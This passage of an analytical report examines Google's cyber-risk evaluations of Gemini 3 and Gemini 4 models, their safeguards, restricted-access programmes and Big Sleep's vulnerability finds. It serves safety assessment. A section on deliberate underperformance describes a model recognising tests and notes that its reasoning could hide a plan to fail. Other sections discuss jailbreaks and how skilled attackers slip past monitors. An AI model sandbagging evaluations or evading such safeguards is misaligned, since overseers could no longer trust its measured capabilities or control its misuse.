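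This is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about Cyber Uplift Level 1, which concerns people who use the model. If a model succeeds at each of four stages 3% of the time, as in the earlier example, a person who checked each result and repeated only the failed stage would need about 133 attempts on average to complete the whole attack, instead of 1.2 million. That person would have to recognise success, and the target's defenders would have to miss many failures. Even so, the difference is very large, and a score that counts only complete attacks does not measure it.

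Scores for partial progress would have made the results more informative. A model that completes three of an attack's four stages scores zero, the same as a model that completes none, though the first might save a skilled attacker most of the work. Google did not report how far Gemini 3 Pro got in any of the 13 attacks, but wrote that it hoped to publish more about them later.

Google had dropped Cyber Autonomy Level 1 two months earlier, but it used a test better suited to that level to decide whether the model had reached the remaining one. It had already acknowledged that poor scores on its older test suites could not rule out uplift.

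The sample is also small, and failing all 13 attacks is compatible with a model that could complete up to about a quarter of similar ones. Google's decision was still probably right, because its cybersecurity experts reviewed the results first and outside testers also found that the model had more trouble with hard tasks. But the evidence that the model can't carry out attacks autonomously is much stronger than the evidence that it doesn't provide enough uplift.

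### The two shortcuts

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges, two of them through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google did not describe the shortcuts, but a typical one would be a password left in a log file, which lets the player skip cracking it. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both without them. To be cautious, Google counted both as solved.

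Counting the two challenges was reasonable for a safety test, where overstating a model's ability is safer than understating it. It also didn't change the verdict. Without them the score is nine of 12, well above the four that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved when it first passed the alert threshold, though Google revised both the challenges and the Framework between the two tests.

The shortcuts matter more for measuring progress. On the crude assumption above, solving nine of 12 challenges means a fourfold saving rather than a twelvefold one. Google could have closed both shortcuts and rerun the challenges to test what its experts called "likely". It also did not say whether any of the Gemini 2.5 models' six successes involved shortcuts.

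Solving a challenge through a shortcut shows less about how a model would perform on real networks than solving it as intended, because a test designer's careless mistake may not resemble the mistakes that companies make. Shortcuts may still be worth counting, even when they make a challenge much easier, because real intruders also look for forgotten passwords, and noticing one is a useful skill.

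### What past attacks cost

To interpret its scores, Google used a study of more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. They included targeted ransomware, data theft, state espionage, attacks on critical national infrastructure, and worms (programs that spread by themselves). One or two experts reviewed each attack and estimated the cost of each of the seven stages. The study is very probably Google's earlier survey of 13 attacks for its attack-chain framework, or an extension of it.

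Google then added an estimate of how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. This second estimate does a lot of work. If AI could automate the same fraction a of every stage, the attack would become 1/(1 − a) times cheaper:

- 50% automation makes it twice as cheap.
- 80% makes it five times as cheap.
- 90% makes it ten times as cheap.
- 95% makes it 20 times as cheap.

An expert who puts the figure at 90% expects twice the saving of one who puts it at 80%, though the two would probably feel that they roughly agreed. An expert who thinks half the work will always need a person rules out more than a twofold saving, whatever a model scores. With one or two experts per attack, a single person's view could decide how Google reads a result.

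This estimate also does not apply directly to any particular model. The study concerns what AI might foreseeably automate, while the benchmark measures what Gemini 3 Pro could do at the time. Suppose the experts thought that AI could take over 80% of the work of reconnaissance, and the model solved half of the reconnaissance challenges. Google might credit the model with 40%, or with much less if it solved them only rarely. Google did not publish its rule for this conversion, if it had one, or its estimates for any stage.

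The study draws its cases from the worst past attacks, so it includes only attacks that somebody thought worth the cost. It can show how much cheaper AI would make another WannaCry, but not which attacks AI would make worthwhile for the first time. For example, no case in the record involves a separate, carefully researched intrusion into each of 5,000 small law firms, because planning that would have been far too expensive in 2015. If a model made it cheap, the study would not measure the change.

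Google used the same study to estimate how well its safeguards worked. If a model could save attackers most of their effort on malware but refuses to write any, the effort needed for that stage goes back up. Google judged that its safeguards "substantially" reduced the risk but gave no figure.

Google did describe the safeguards more fully than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They include filters on users' requests and training meant to make the model refuse help that would concretely advance an attack, but still answer abstract or textbook questions. For example, the model is allowed to analyse publicly known exploits and vulnerabilities, and to answer general questions about offensive security if they name no target and the information is easy to find.

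That boundary is difficult to maintain. Writing an exploit for a known vulnerability is one of the bottleneck tasks in Google's own benchmark, and analysing a public exploit is often the first half of that work. Defenders need the same analysis to tell whether their systems are at risk, so a stricter rule would hinder them too.

### How much of the rise came from the model

Google changed the test conditions for Gemini 3 Pro and warned that the results were not strictly comparable with those of its predecessors. The increase from six hard challenges solved to 11 may therefore partly reflect the new conditions, not just a better model.

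| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Which model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per challenge | 100 | 75 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Steps per attempt | 40 | More than 40 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Web search | No | Yes | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Tool for reading long files (Linux) | No | Yes | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Python on Windows | No | Yes | Gemini 3 Pro |

The newer model had fewer attempts, so the number of attempts can explain almost none of this rise. Luck is also a poor explanation. Gemini 3 Pro failed only one hard challenge, so it must have solved at least five of the six that the older model failed. If the older model's true success rate on those six had been 0.5% per attempt, it would have had only a one-in-20 chance of failing all 600 attempts. Even at that rate, with 75 new attempts at each challenge, it would have had only about a 1% chance of solving five or more.

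Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives 30 to 50 attempts per key skills challenge, not 100. Google may have retested the model for the comparison, especially as it had revised some of the challenges since then. If the six successes came from 50 attempts, the same calculation gives about 14%, which makes luck a possible, though still unlikely, explanation.

Comparisons with Gemini 2.0 are much less reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved at most one hard challenge, with roughly 25 attempts at each. Its 11 or more failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.1% per attempt. At that rate, 75 attempts at each challenge would have turned about six of the 11 failures into successes with no improvement in the model. The extra attempts could therefore explain much of the rise on a chart from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3.

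Steps and tools are different because they can make an impossible task possible. If the shortest solution to a challenge takes 55 steps, a model limited to 40 will fail however many times it tries. With a higher limit, the same model might succeed on most attempts. Web search could help just as much with a known vulnerability, because somebody may have published an exploit or a detailed explanation of the flaw. Google kept the challenges private, but other people can still publish information about the flaws if they exist in real software.

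Calculation can't separate these effects from the improvement in the model, but Google could do so just by running Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 12 hard challenges with the newer tools and limits. At 75 attempts per challenge, that would take 900 attempts. If Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved six, the whole rise would be due to the model. If it solved nine, the new conditions would account for three of the five extra successes.

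None of this matters very much for judging how dangerous the model is. Attackers have web search and no limit of 40 steps, so the more generous conditions are also more realistic. That makes 11 of 12 the better estimate of what an attacker could get from the model. The changes also strengthen Google's verdict a little. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same tools for the whole-attack challenges, it failed all of them under the most favourable conditions Google had yet given a Gemini model.

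### Checks for deliberate underperformance

The verdict depends on the model's failures, so it is reliable only if the model was trying. Google's automated checks found no sandbagging in any risk area. In two areas outside cyber, machine learning research and misalignment, staff also reviewed transcripts manually and found several in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one case, the model reasoned that its instructions were "likely a test" of whether it would change its own settings. Google separately examined outputs from the training that follows the model's main training run. In these, the model expressed frustration in response to contradictory or impossible situations, and in one output it wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

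A model must recognize a test to fail it on purpose, but recognizing a test doesn't prove that it did so. Google's evidence also depends on the model's written reasoning being honest. Google judged 99.98% of the reasoning it sampled to be comprehensible, and argued that a model that needs to reason in writing to solve a hard task would struggle to hide a plan to fail it. The argument is plausible for 2025, though weakest for tasks a model can do without much reasoning.

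The cyber results offer some reassurance that Gemini 3 Pro was not hiding its abilities. It solved 11 of 12 professional-level hacking challenges and triggered an alert, which would be unlikely if it were deliberately underperforming throughout. It could have recognised that only the whole-attack challenges counted and underperformed on those, but nothing Google reported suggests this.

### The later Gemini 3 models

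Google continued to release Gemini 3 models until September 2026. The first was a smaller model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* referred readers to the results for Gemini 3 Pro. Four later model cards contain separate conclusions about cyber capabilities.

| Model | Date of card | Basis of the assessment | Verdict on Cyber Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Full evaluation, with additional cyber tests | Above the alert threshold, below the level |
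| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro, with additional cyber tests | Below the level |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro, with additional cyber tests | Below the level |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Evaluation under version 3.1 of the Framework | Above the alert threshold, below the level |

None of these cards gives a score on either set of challenges. Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but not how much better or whether it had completed any of the 13 whole attacks. Gemini models had already solved almost all the single-skill challenges, so the number of whole attacks Gemini 3.1 Pro completed would have shown how close it was to the level.

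The 3.1 Pro card reports that the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think mode than without it once Google counted the cost of the extra computing. Suppose one Deep Think attempt costs as much as ten ordinary ones. If an ordinary attempt succeeds 3% of the time, ten of them have about a 26% chance of at least one success, so a Deep Think attempt must succeed more than 26% of the time to be worth the money. Counting the cost is sensible because attackers also have to pay for their computing. Even when Google allowed a great deal of computing, Deep Think did not seem to make the model more capable.

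For the next two models, Google relied mainly on comparison with earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) says the model excelled at coding and at working as an agent but had no "material increases in performance" relevant to frontier safety compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the card for its successor, makes the same argument. It also mentions stronger safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

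The comparison fits poorly with other results in the same card. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 37% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 49%. Software engineering and whole attacks both require keeping track of a long series of commands and recovering from mistakes, though a model can improve at one without improving equally at the other. The additional cyber tests were therefore essential, but Google published only their conclusion.

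The cyber entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is even shorter, giving only the verdict and a note that safeguards remain in place. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by contrast, explains what the model could do, what it lacked and why Google placed it below the level. The card refers readers to a separate safety report. The model scored 65% on DeepSWE.

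Google did publish some scores for finding vulnerabilities, mostly to promote versions of its models specialised for security work. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber was significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash at finding critical flaws in complex software such as the Chrome browser. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general model released about three weeks later, outperformed 3.5 Flash Cyber on another of Google's tests, which covers flaws in 20 programming languages. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that 3.7 Flash succeeded on 58.9% of tasks and 3.5 Flash Cyber on 46.6%.

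These tests cover only one part of an attack, so they can't show whether a model had reached the level. But the results show that general Gemini models were improving quickly at a skill that can be an expensive bottleneck, while the published verdict stayed the same.

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last Gemini 3 release before Gemini 4, on 2 September 2026, alongside a cyber version with restricted access (Constantin, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*). According to Zeeb, Google attributed the coding and reasoning gains in both versions, including the one on general sale, partly to training on cybersecurity. The general version scored 74% on DeepSWE, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-bench 4.0, which tests longer and more varied work, it scored 19%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 52%.

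## Gemini 4 and the cyber level Google could not rule out

In October 2026, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had solved all 12 of its simulated end-to-end attacks, up from five for the previous generation. Google concluded that it could not rule out that Argon had reached Cyber Uplift Level 1. It had placed earlier models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash, below that level.

### What the perfect score shows

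Eleven months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had failed every whole attack. The set had 13 challenges then, so the test was not quite the same, but luck is unlikely to explain the rise since. If the 12 challenges were a random sample of similar ones, five successes would be compatible with a true solve rate of 15% to 72%, and 12 successes with a rate of 74% to 100%.

The model may have improved more gradually than its scores did. Like the earlier estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, the table assumes that each attack has four equally difficult stages and that the model attempts it 75 times.

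| Success rate at each stage | Success rate for the whole attack | Attacks solved at least once, on average (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| 29% | 0.7% | 5.0 |
| 45% | 4.1% | 11.5 |
| 60% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 90% | 66% | 12.0 |

On these assumptions, a model whose success rate at each stage rose from 29% to 45% would solve 11 or 12 attacks instead of five. It would still fail about 24 of every 25 attempts, but a model that failed only one attempt in three would score about the same.

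An attacker could afford many failed attempts. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) gives an introductory price of $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model writes, which later doubles. If an attempt cost $20 and one in 25 succeeded, each success would cost about $500 in computing. Google's experts had estimated that weaponization alone cost an average of more than $200,000 in the famous attacks they studied. Those attacks were far larger than a simulation, so comparing the two figures would not show how much an attacker would save. But the price of the model would seldom stop a serious criminal, though the target's defenders might if they noticed the failed attempts.

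Google had also raised the limit on a single response from 64,000 tokens to a million, which lets Argon reason and write for hundreds of thousands of tokens in one run. Earlier models did worst on long sequences of steps, so the higher limit may explain part of the rise, though attackers who use Argon have the same limit.

Another test supports the same conclusion. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, had Argon probe live web systems without seeing their source code. According to Zorz, Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised model only four weeks older, at mapping the parts an attacker could reach, finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they were real. These tasks involve reconnaissance and exploitation, which were Gemini 2.0 Flash's weakest areas on Google's first attack-chain test.

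### Why Google could not settle the question

Google defines Cyber Uplift Level 1 by additional harm, which no hacking test can measure. A perfect score on such a test therefore does not prove that a model has reached the level.

Because Gemini 3 Pro completed no whole attacks, Google could argue that it lacked an ability that severe harm would probably require. Google could not make that argument about Argon after its score, but the score did not provide an estimate of the harm either. Five solved attacks had apparently not been enough to put the level in doubt, since Google judged all the Gemini 3 models, at least up to 3.7 Flash, to be "below the level", so the doubt began somewhere between five and 12 solved attacks.

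When Google says it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the level, it is describing its evidence, not claiming that the model has reached it. If Google's experts thought there was a 40% chance that a model was at the level, "reached" would probably be wrong, and "not reached" would hide a large risk.

Under version 3.1 of the Framework, Google has the same duties whether a model has reached the critical level or Google cannot rule that out. Google clears a model without further conditions only if its assessment indicates that the model has reached no critical or tracked level. A model whose assessment leaves the critical level open does not meet that condition, so it needs an approved safety case before external release. Its weights also need Security Level 2+ or other security that Google judges adequate.

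Treating doubtful cases this way is sensible because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If Argon turns out to be below the level, Google will have annoyed some users with unnecessary refusals, and it can loosen its filters within days. If Google had released the model without safeguards and it turned out to be at the level, attackers would already have used it.

The difference in wording could matter for one commitment. Google aims to share information with government authorities if it assesses that a model "has reached" a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Read literally, this does not cover a model that only might have reached that level. This gap probably made little difference for Argon, because Google was already taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

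OpenAI used almost the same words about its Astra model, writing that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It announced this the day after reaching the conclusion.

The verdict on Argon also gives a rough idea of how much warning Google's alert threshold provided. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the threshold in March 2025, about 18 months before Google first gave Argon to outsiders. In 2025 Google thought a model might reach the cyber level within a few months, so it had more time than it feared. The comparison is imperfect because Google redefined the level in between.

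### The safety case

When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers the quality of the safeguards, how likely people are to misuse the model, how much harm they could do and how widely it plans to release the model. It may also consider improvements that come after the assessment, such as a better harness that lets attackers get more out of the same model.

Google describes several layers of safeguards for Argon in its safety report. Training shapes what the model will agree to do. Other safeguards act while the model is answering, such as classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or an answer is likely to help an attacker. After launch, Google monitors how people use the model and takes action against accounts. Zorz reports that monitors also follow Argon's reasoning and actions, and stop it when necessary.

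Several layers of safeguards can be much stronger than one, depending on who gets through each layer. For example, if 1,000 people want help with a serious attack, training and classifiers might stop 900 of them. If monitoring then catches 80% of the remaining 100, 20 people succeed. But those 100 are probably the most skilled, and they may also know how to make their activity look innocent. If monitoring catches only 20% of them, 80 people succeed. Testing each layer separately on ordinary misuse would miss this fourfold difference.

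Google tests what share of harmful requests its cyber safeguards catch across the range they are meant to handle (coverage) and how well they withstand deliberate attempts to get around them (adversarial robustness). It also considers the severity of jailbreaks, which matters because a jailbreak that works for one question helps an attacker much less than one that works for nearly all of them.

Even a very good result on such tests can be misleading because an attacker can try many times and needs only one success, which is also why a model gets credit for one success in many attempts. If safeguards block 99% of harmful requests, and each rewording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 versions has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If Google closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10%. Closing accounts can therefore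 add a lot of protection to an imperfect classifier if attackers can't easily open new ones.

### The Fairwind Program

A hospital's security team and an intruder may send identical requests for a working exploit for the same file server. A classifier that relies only on the text must either block both requests or allow both, so Google vets the people who ask.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber would be available only to governments and trusted partners, in a limited pilot. On 2 September, Google launched a larger scheme, the Fairwind Program, with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 participating partners. Google gave priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and makers of software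 that many others depend on.

These partners use the model with CodeMender, Google's harness for finding, checking and fixing vulnerabilities. Flynn wrote that they could produce verified patches in minutes, compared with weeks for manual fixes. Installing a patch across a large organisation still takes time, so the total time to secure a system will usually shrink proportionally less.

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber had strong scores for a small, cheap model. Plumb (2026), in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, reports these:

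- 86.2% on CyberGym, a public cybersecurity benchmark
- over 70% on Google's internal test of finding vulnerabilities in 20 programming languages, very probably the one on which Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber had scored 46.6%
- 47.2% on CWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix vulnerabilities.

Percentages on different benchmarks are not directly comparable, but the low score for fixing flaws matters because defenders need to fix flaws as well as find them. A model that is much better at finding flaws than fixing them helps attackers more, unless defenders get it earlier or have people to do the repairs. Four weeks later, Argon scored 68% on CWE-Bench, which tied for first place, so Google's models were at least improving quickly at fixing flaws.

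For Argon, Google went further and offered Fairwind defenders a version without cyber guardrails, which it also gave to its internal teams. Under version 3.1 of the Framework, Google considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against misuse by its staff.

The conditions for outsiders are stricter than for an ordinary customer. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the page that describes the scheme:

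- Google checks an organisation's security history and its record of ethical conduct.
- Only the organisation's own cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing teams may use the models.
- Users must log in with a form of multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, and the organisation must track who uses the models and how.
- Partners may not share, redistribute or sell their access.
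- Partners may use the models for tasks that could also serve an attacker, such as authorised attack simulations and malware analysis, but only for defence or academic research.

These conditions are reasonable, but the more organisations have access, the more likely it is that at least one will let it be misused. If each of 650 organisations had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an intruder or a dishonest employee misuse its access, the chance of at least one case in a year would be about 48%. This would do less damage than a theft of the weights, because the model stays on Google's servers and Google can cut off the account. But the person misusing it would have a model without the safeguards that the public version's safety case depends on.

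Fairwind is also a commercial programme. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind directs non-customers to sign up. This gives Google some useful information about the organisations it is vetting. It also means that Google both decides which organisations can be trusted with the model and sells them access to it.

### Thirteen days between defenders and everyone else

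Google gave Argon to vetted defenders on 30 September and released it generally on 13 October. It had said that the wider release would start with paying API users and Google AI Ultra subscribers. Between the two releases, according to Zorz, Google was still adjusting the guardrails using early testers' feedback. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the general release, presented the company's approach to the model's safety.

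Flynn had described early access as a "vital adaptation window" in which defenders could strengthen their systems before attackers got the same abilities. In thirteen days, a software company might find and fix a serious flaw, but many of its customers would not yet have installed the update.

The defenders' advantage could outlast the general release, however, because the public version has guardrails. As long as those work, a vetted defender can do things with Argon that a criminal can't. The length of the head start therefore depends mostly on how long attackers take to get around the guardrails or find an equally capable model elsewhere. It would be 13 days if someone published a reliable jailbreak on release day, and more than six months if attackers needed six months after the release.

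The order of release was much better than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could use for weeks before Google disclosed that the model had passed the alert threshold.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for finding flaws, proving that attackers could exploit them and producing patches. Google limited access to trusted defenders. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article from an AI-assisted news site, reports a score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark. Google measured its published cyber scores with the guardrails off.

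Testing without guardrails was the right way to measure the model's ability. A model that refuses a task because it looks dangerous gets the same zero as a model that can't do it, so testing with guardrails could make a dangerous model look safe. Scores without guardrails also show the capability available to vetted defenders and, roughly, to a thief who stole the weights and removed the protections. They don't show what an ordinary user could do with a guarded version.

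| Model | First available | Main published cyber results | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September 2026 | 86.2% on CyberGym, 47.2% on CWE-Bench | Fairwind partners |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | All 12 whole attacks, 68% on CWE-Bench | Fairwind partners without cyber guardrails, then general release with them |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro | Trusted defenders |

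SEC-bench Pro can't show whether Carbon has reached Cyber Uplift Level 1, just as the other vulnerability tests couldn't for earlier models. But given the verdict on Argon, Google could hardly place Carbon clearly below that level if Carbon is at least as good as Argon at carrying out attacks. Restricting access to a model lowers the risk from it but doesn't change what it can do.

Restricting access to a model can affect when Google has to decide whether it has reached the level. Under version 3.1, Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, but only if its governance body finds the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached the level. This is a good rule for a small release, since the assessment would not change the decision. Google's example of such a release is one to "a small number of trusted testers". A release to all of Fairwind's partners, more than 650 organisations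 in September, would fit that description poorly.

### Google as its own examiner

A critic could fairly object that Google evaluated its own model. The company defined Cyber Uplift Level 1, had a vendor help build the challenges, ran them and interpreted the results. Google's own governance body then had to accept the safety case.

This objection is weak when applied to Argon's score. A company that wanted to make its model look safe would not report a perfect result on its hardest attack simulations, or conclude that the model might have reached its danger level. That conclusion partly served Google's interests, because offensive skill is a selling point for a product aimed at defenders, but it also brought obligations that a verdict of "not reached" would have avoided.

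The objection to self-marking is much stronger for the safety case. Once Google had decided that it could not rule out the level, general release depended on showing that the safeguards were good enough, and Google had a strong commercial reason to find that they were. The safety report has about one page on how well the cyber safeguards cover harmful requests and about one more on how well they resist attack. The assessment of harmful manipulation, another of the Framework's risk areas, takes up about 11 pages, though length is a crude measure of evidence.

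Google's report on Argon includes independent external cyber testing and work with other third parties. Zorz reports that outside red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested the safeguards against misuse, and that Google joined the US government's pre-release process. These outside checks make it harder for Google to overlook a serious weakness. But the US process is voluntary, and the checks would fully answer the objection only if the outsiders could publish their findings and stop a release they thought unsafe.

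Outsiders can check the safeguards more easily than the alert threshold, which is secret. The public version of Argon has been available since 13 October, and a researcher with ordinary access can test how it handles harmful requests. If the safeguards are weak, researchers have a reasonable chance of finding out, and so do attackers.

### Measuring the next model

In less than a year, Gemini models went from solving none of the whole attacks to solving all of them. The set is still somewhat useful for testing smaller Gemini 4 models, because a low score would be evidence that a model is much less capable than Argon. But a model stronger than Argon could not solve more of the attacks than Argon did.

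When Google updates a model, it may run a lighter set of automated tests to confirm that the new version is still below a critical level. The whole-attack tests can't confirm this for any version that solves them all, which also weakens this shortcut.

Google could get more information from the same 12 challenges by reporting the share of attempts that succeed. That would distinguish a model that succeeds in 4% of its attempts from one that succeeds in 66%, even if both solve nearly every challenge at least once. Google could also add human defenders to block the model during the attack, or measure uplift directly by comparing how people perform with and without the model.

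A harder benchmark would still leave a gap in the Framework, which has no Cyber Uplift Level 2 and no higher alert threshold. For machine learning research, by contrast, Google has two levels. It recommends Security Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and Security Level 4 for one that could replace whole research teams. A future Gemini model could be ten times as useful to attackers as Argon and still fall under the same cyber level, with the same recommended security. Google would have to update its safety case if the old argument no longer held, but it would have no new threshold to use as a warning that this point was near.

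## Big Sleep and the discovery of real vulnerabilities

On 1 November 2024 Google announced that Gemini 1.5 Pro, working inside a specialised system called Big Sleep, had found a previously unknown security flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. This would have been hard to predict from Google's capture-the-flag results. Even the next generation, Gemini 2.0, solved almost none of the Hack the Box challenges.

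### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Google's Project Zero team began in mid-2023 and described in June 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two of the team's researchers, thought that existing tests made language models work in a way no human researcher would. Their main example was Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests, which gave a model the source code of a small program. The model had to reply with an input that would make the program misbehave, without first writing out its reasoning or running the program.

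Naptime gave the model four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source code of a function and the places where the rest of the program uses it
- a script runner for Python, for exact calculations and for building precise inputs
- a debugger, which runs the program on an input and can pause it to show what is in memory
- a reporter, with which the model declares success or gives up.

With these tools the model can form a hypothesis about a flaw and test it. In an invented example, it reads a function that copies a user's name into a 32-byte space without checking its length. It guesses that a longer name will overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, so it writes a script that produces a 40-byte name and runs the program with it. The program doesn't crash. The debugger shows that an earlier function cuts every name to 30 bytes, so the model looks for a route to the same code that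 avoids this step, and tries again. When it reports success, a separate controller checks that the program crashed.

Naptime largely solves the problem of false alarms by requiring the model to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A wrong guess wastes some computing time, but nobody has to investigate it. In its first tests of Gemini, Google had asked models to judge isolated functions, and their accuracy was low.

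Project Zero's best scores came from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but Gemini 1.5 Pro also improved greatly:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 28% | 35% | 26% | 60% |

On the harder test, the tools improved the model's score only when it could make repeated attempts. With Meta's prompt, the score had almost stopped rising by 20 attempts. With Naptime, it reached 68% after 40 attempts, and 76% after 20 attempts when Project Zero raised the limit from 16 to 32 steps per attempt.

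A small change to the prompt could matter as much as the tools. Meta did not mention in its prompt for the buffer overflow test that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to 72% with 20 attempts.

They also found that the harder test had a shortcut Meta had not intended, an easy way to crash many of the programs. Removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 76% to 55% but Gemini 1.5 Pro's only from 60% to 58%, which put Gemini ahead.

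Despite the results, Glazunov and Brand's team believed that such tools still needed "substantial progress" before they could make a meaningful difference to its daily work. The test programs were small, always contained a flaw and always took their input from the command line. A real researcher has to decide where to look in a large program and work out what an attacker could control.

### Variant analysis and the first SQLite flaw

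Researchers can decide where to look by using variant analysis, in which they start from a flaw that developers have already fixed and search for similar ones. For example, if a programmer has added a missing length check to the code that opens PNG images, the code that opens GIF images may lack the same check. Researchers learn from the fix what kind of mistake to look for and roughly where.

Attackers can use the same method. The Big Sleep team said it chose the method mainly because people kept discovering real attacks that used variants of already patched flaws, and fuzzing was not catching those variants (quoted in Willison, 2024).

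Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them random, to see whether any crash it. It takes few resources and is effective, but it can miss flaws that appear only under rare combinations of conditions. If a flaw needs one exact 32-bit number, a purely random guess has about a one-in-four-billion chance of hitting it. Many fuzzers improve on random guessing by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code, but that may not help if the faulty code runs normally for every other value. A model that reads the code can sometimes identify the value that triggers the flaw.

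To search SQLite, the Big Sleep team, drawn from Project Zero and Google DeepMind, collected recent changes to the program and discarded the trivial ones. The team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the remaining changes with their descriptions and asked it to look for related problems still in the code. The model found a stack buffer underflow, an error in which a program uses memory just before the start of the space reserved for some data. Such errors can crash a program and sometimes let an attacker take control of it.

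The existing fuzzing set-ups had missed the flaw partly because they either left out the affected component or used an older version without the flaw. The team then ran a fuzzer with a more suitable set-up for 150 hours of processor time, and it still did not find it.

The team reported the problem in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not appeared in an official release, so ordinary users were not at risk. The model worked out what was wrong and produced an input that demonstrated it, after people had built the tools, chosen the program and prepared the list of changes.

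Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the Big Sleep team's warning that its results were "highly experimental". The team thought a fuzzer designed for a particular program would probably be at least as effective.

### A flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025 Google announced a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. According to Google's *A summer of security*, only attackers had known about the flaw, and they were about to use it. Google believed Big Sleep was the first AI agent to directly stop an attempt to exploit a real vulnerability.

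This find depended on people. Techzine reports that Google's threat intelligence staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing something but could not identify the underlying flaw, and that Big Sleep used their information to find it. Knowing that a flaw probably exists, and roughly where, makes a search far easier, much as an earlier fix does in variant analysis.

The claim about imminent exploitation is plausible but hard to check, because the evidence came from Google's own intelligence and the attack never happened. Google also called the flaw "critical", but Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI* gives it a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which is high on the usual scale, one grade below critical.

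In August 2025 Google published a list of 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. It withheld technical details until developers could release patches. According to Particle.news, the agent found and reproduced each flaw on its own, and human experts checked each report before Google sent it out. Twenty confirmed finds suggest that Big Sleep's first discovery was not just luck, although the count does not measure how serious the flaws were or how much computing the search took.

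### Chrome in 2026

The largest published numbers are for Google's browser, Chrome. In 2025, Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's graphics code and in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in web pages. Google says the Chrome team built a new harness in early 2026 that used Gemini to search the rest of the browser's code with fewer false alarms. One flaw it found had been in the code for more than 13 years, and SecurityWeek reports a severity score of 9.8 for that flaw.

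Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. Those earlier releases therefore averaged fewer than 47 fixes each, while these two averaged 536. By late July, Google had fixed over 1,800 Chrome security flaws in 2026.

Google said AI had driven the surge, but the totals include every security fix, regardless of how the flaw was found. When SecurityWeek asked earlier in the year how many Chrome flaws AI had found and with which model, Google did not respond. The Chrome team had also adapted its harness to work with other models, including open-weight models. The totals are good evidence that AI has changed how Google finds flaws, but they can't show how much of the change is due to Gemini.

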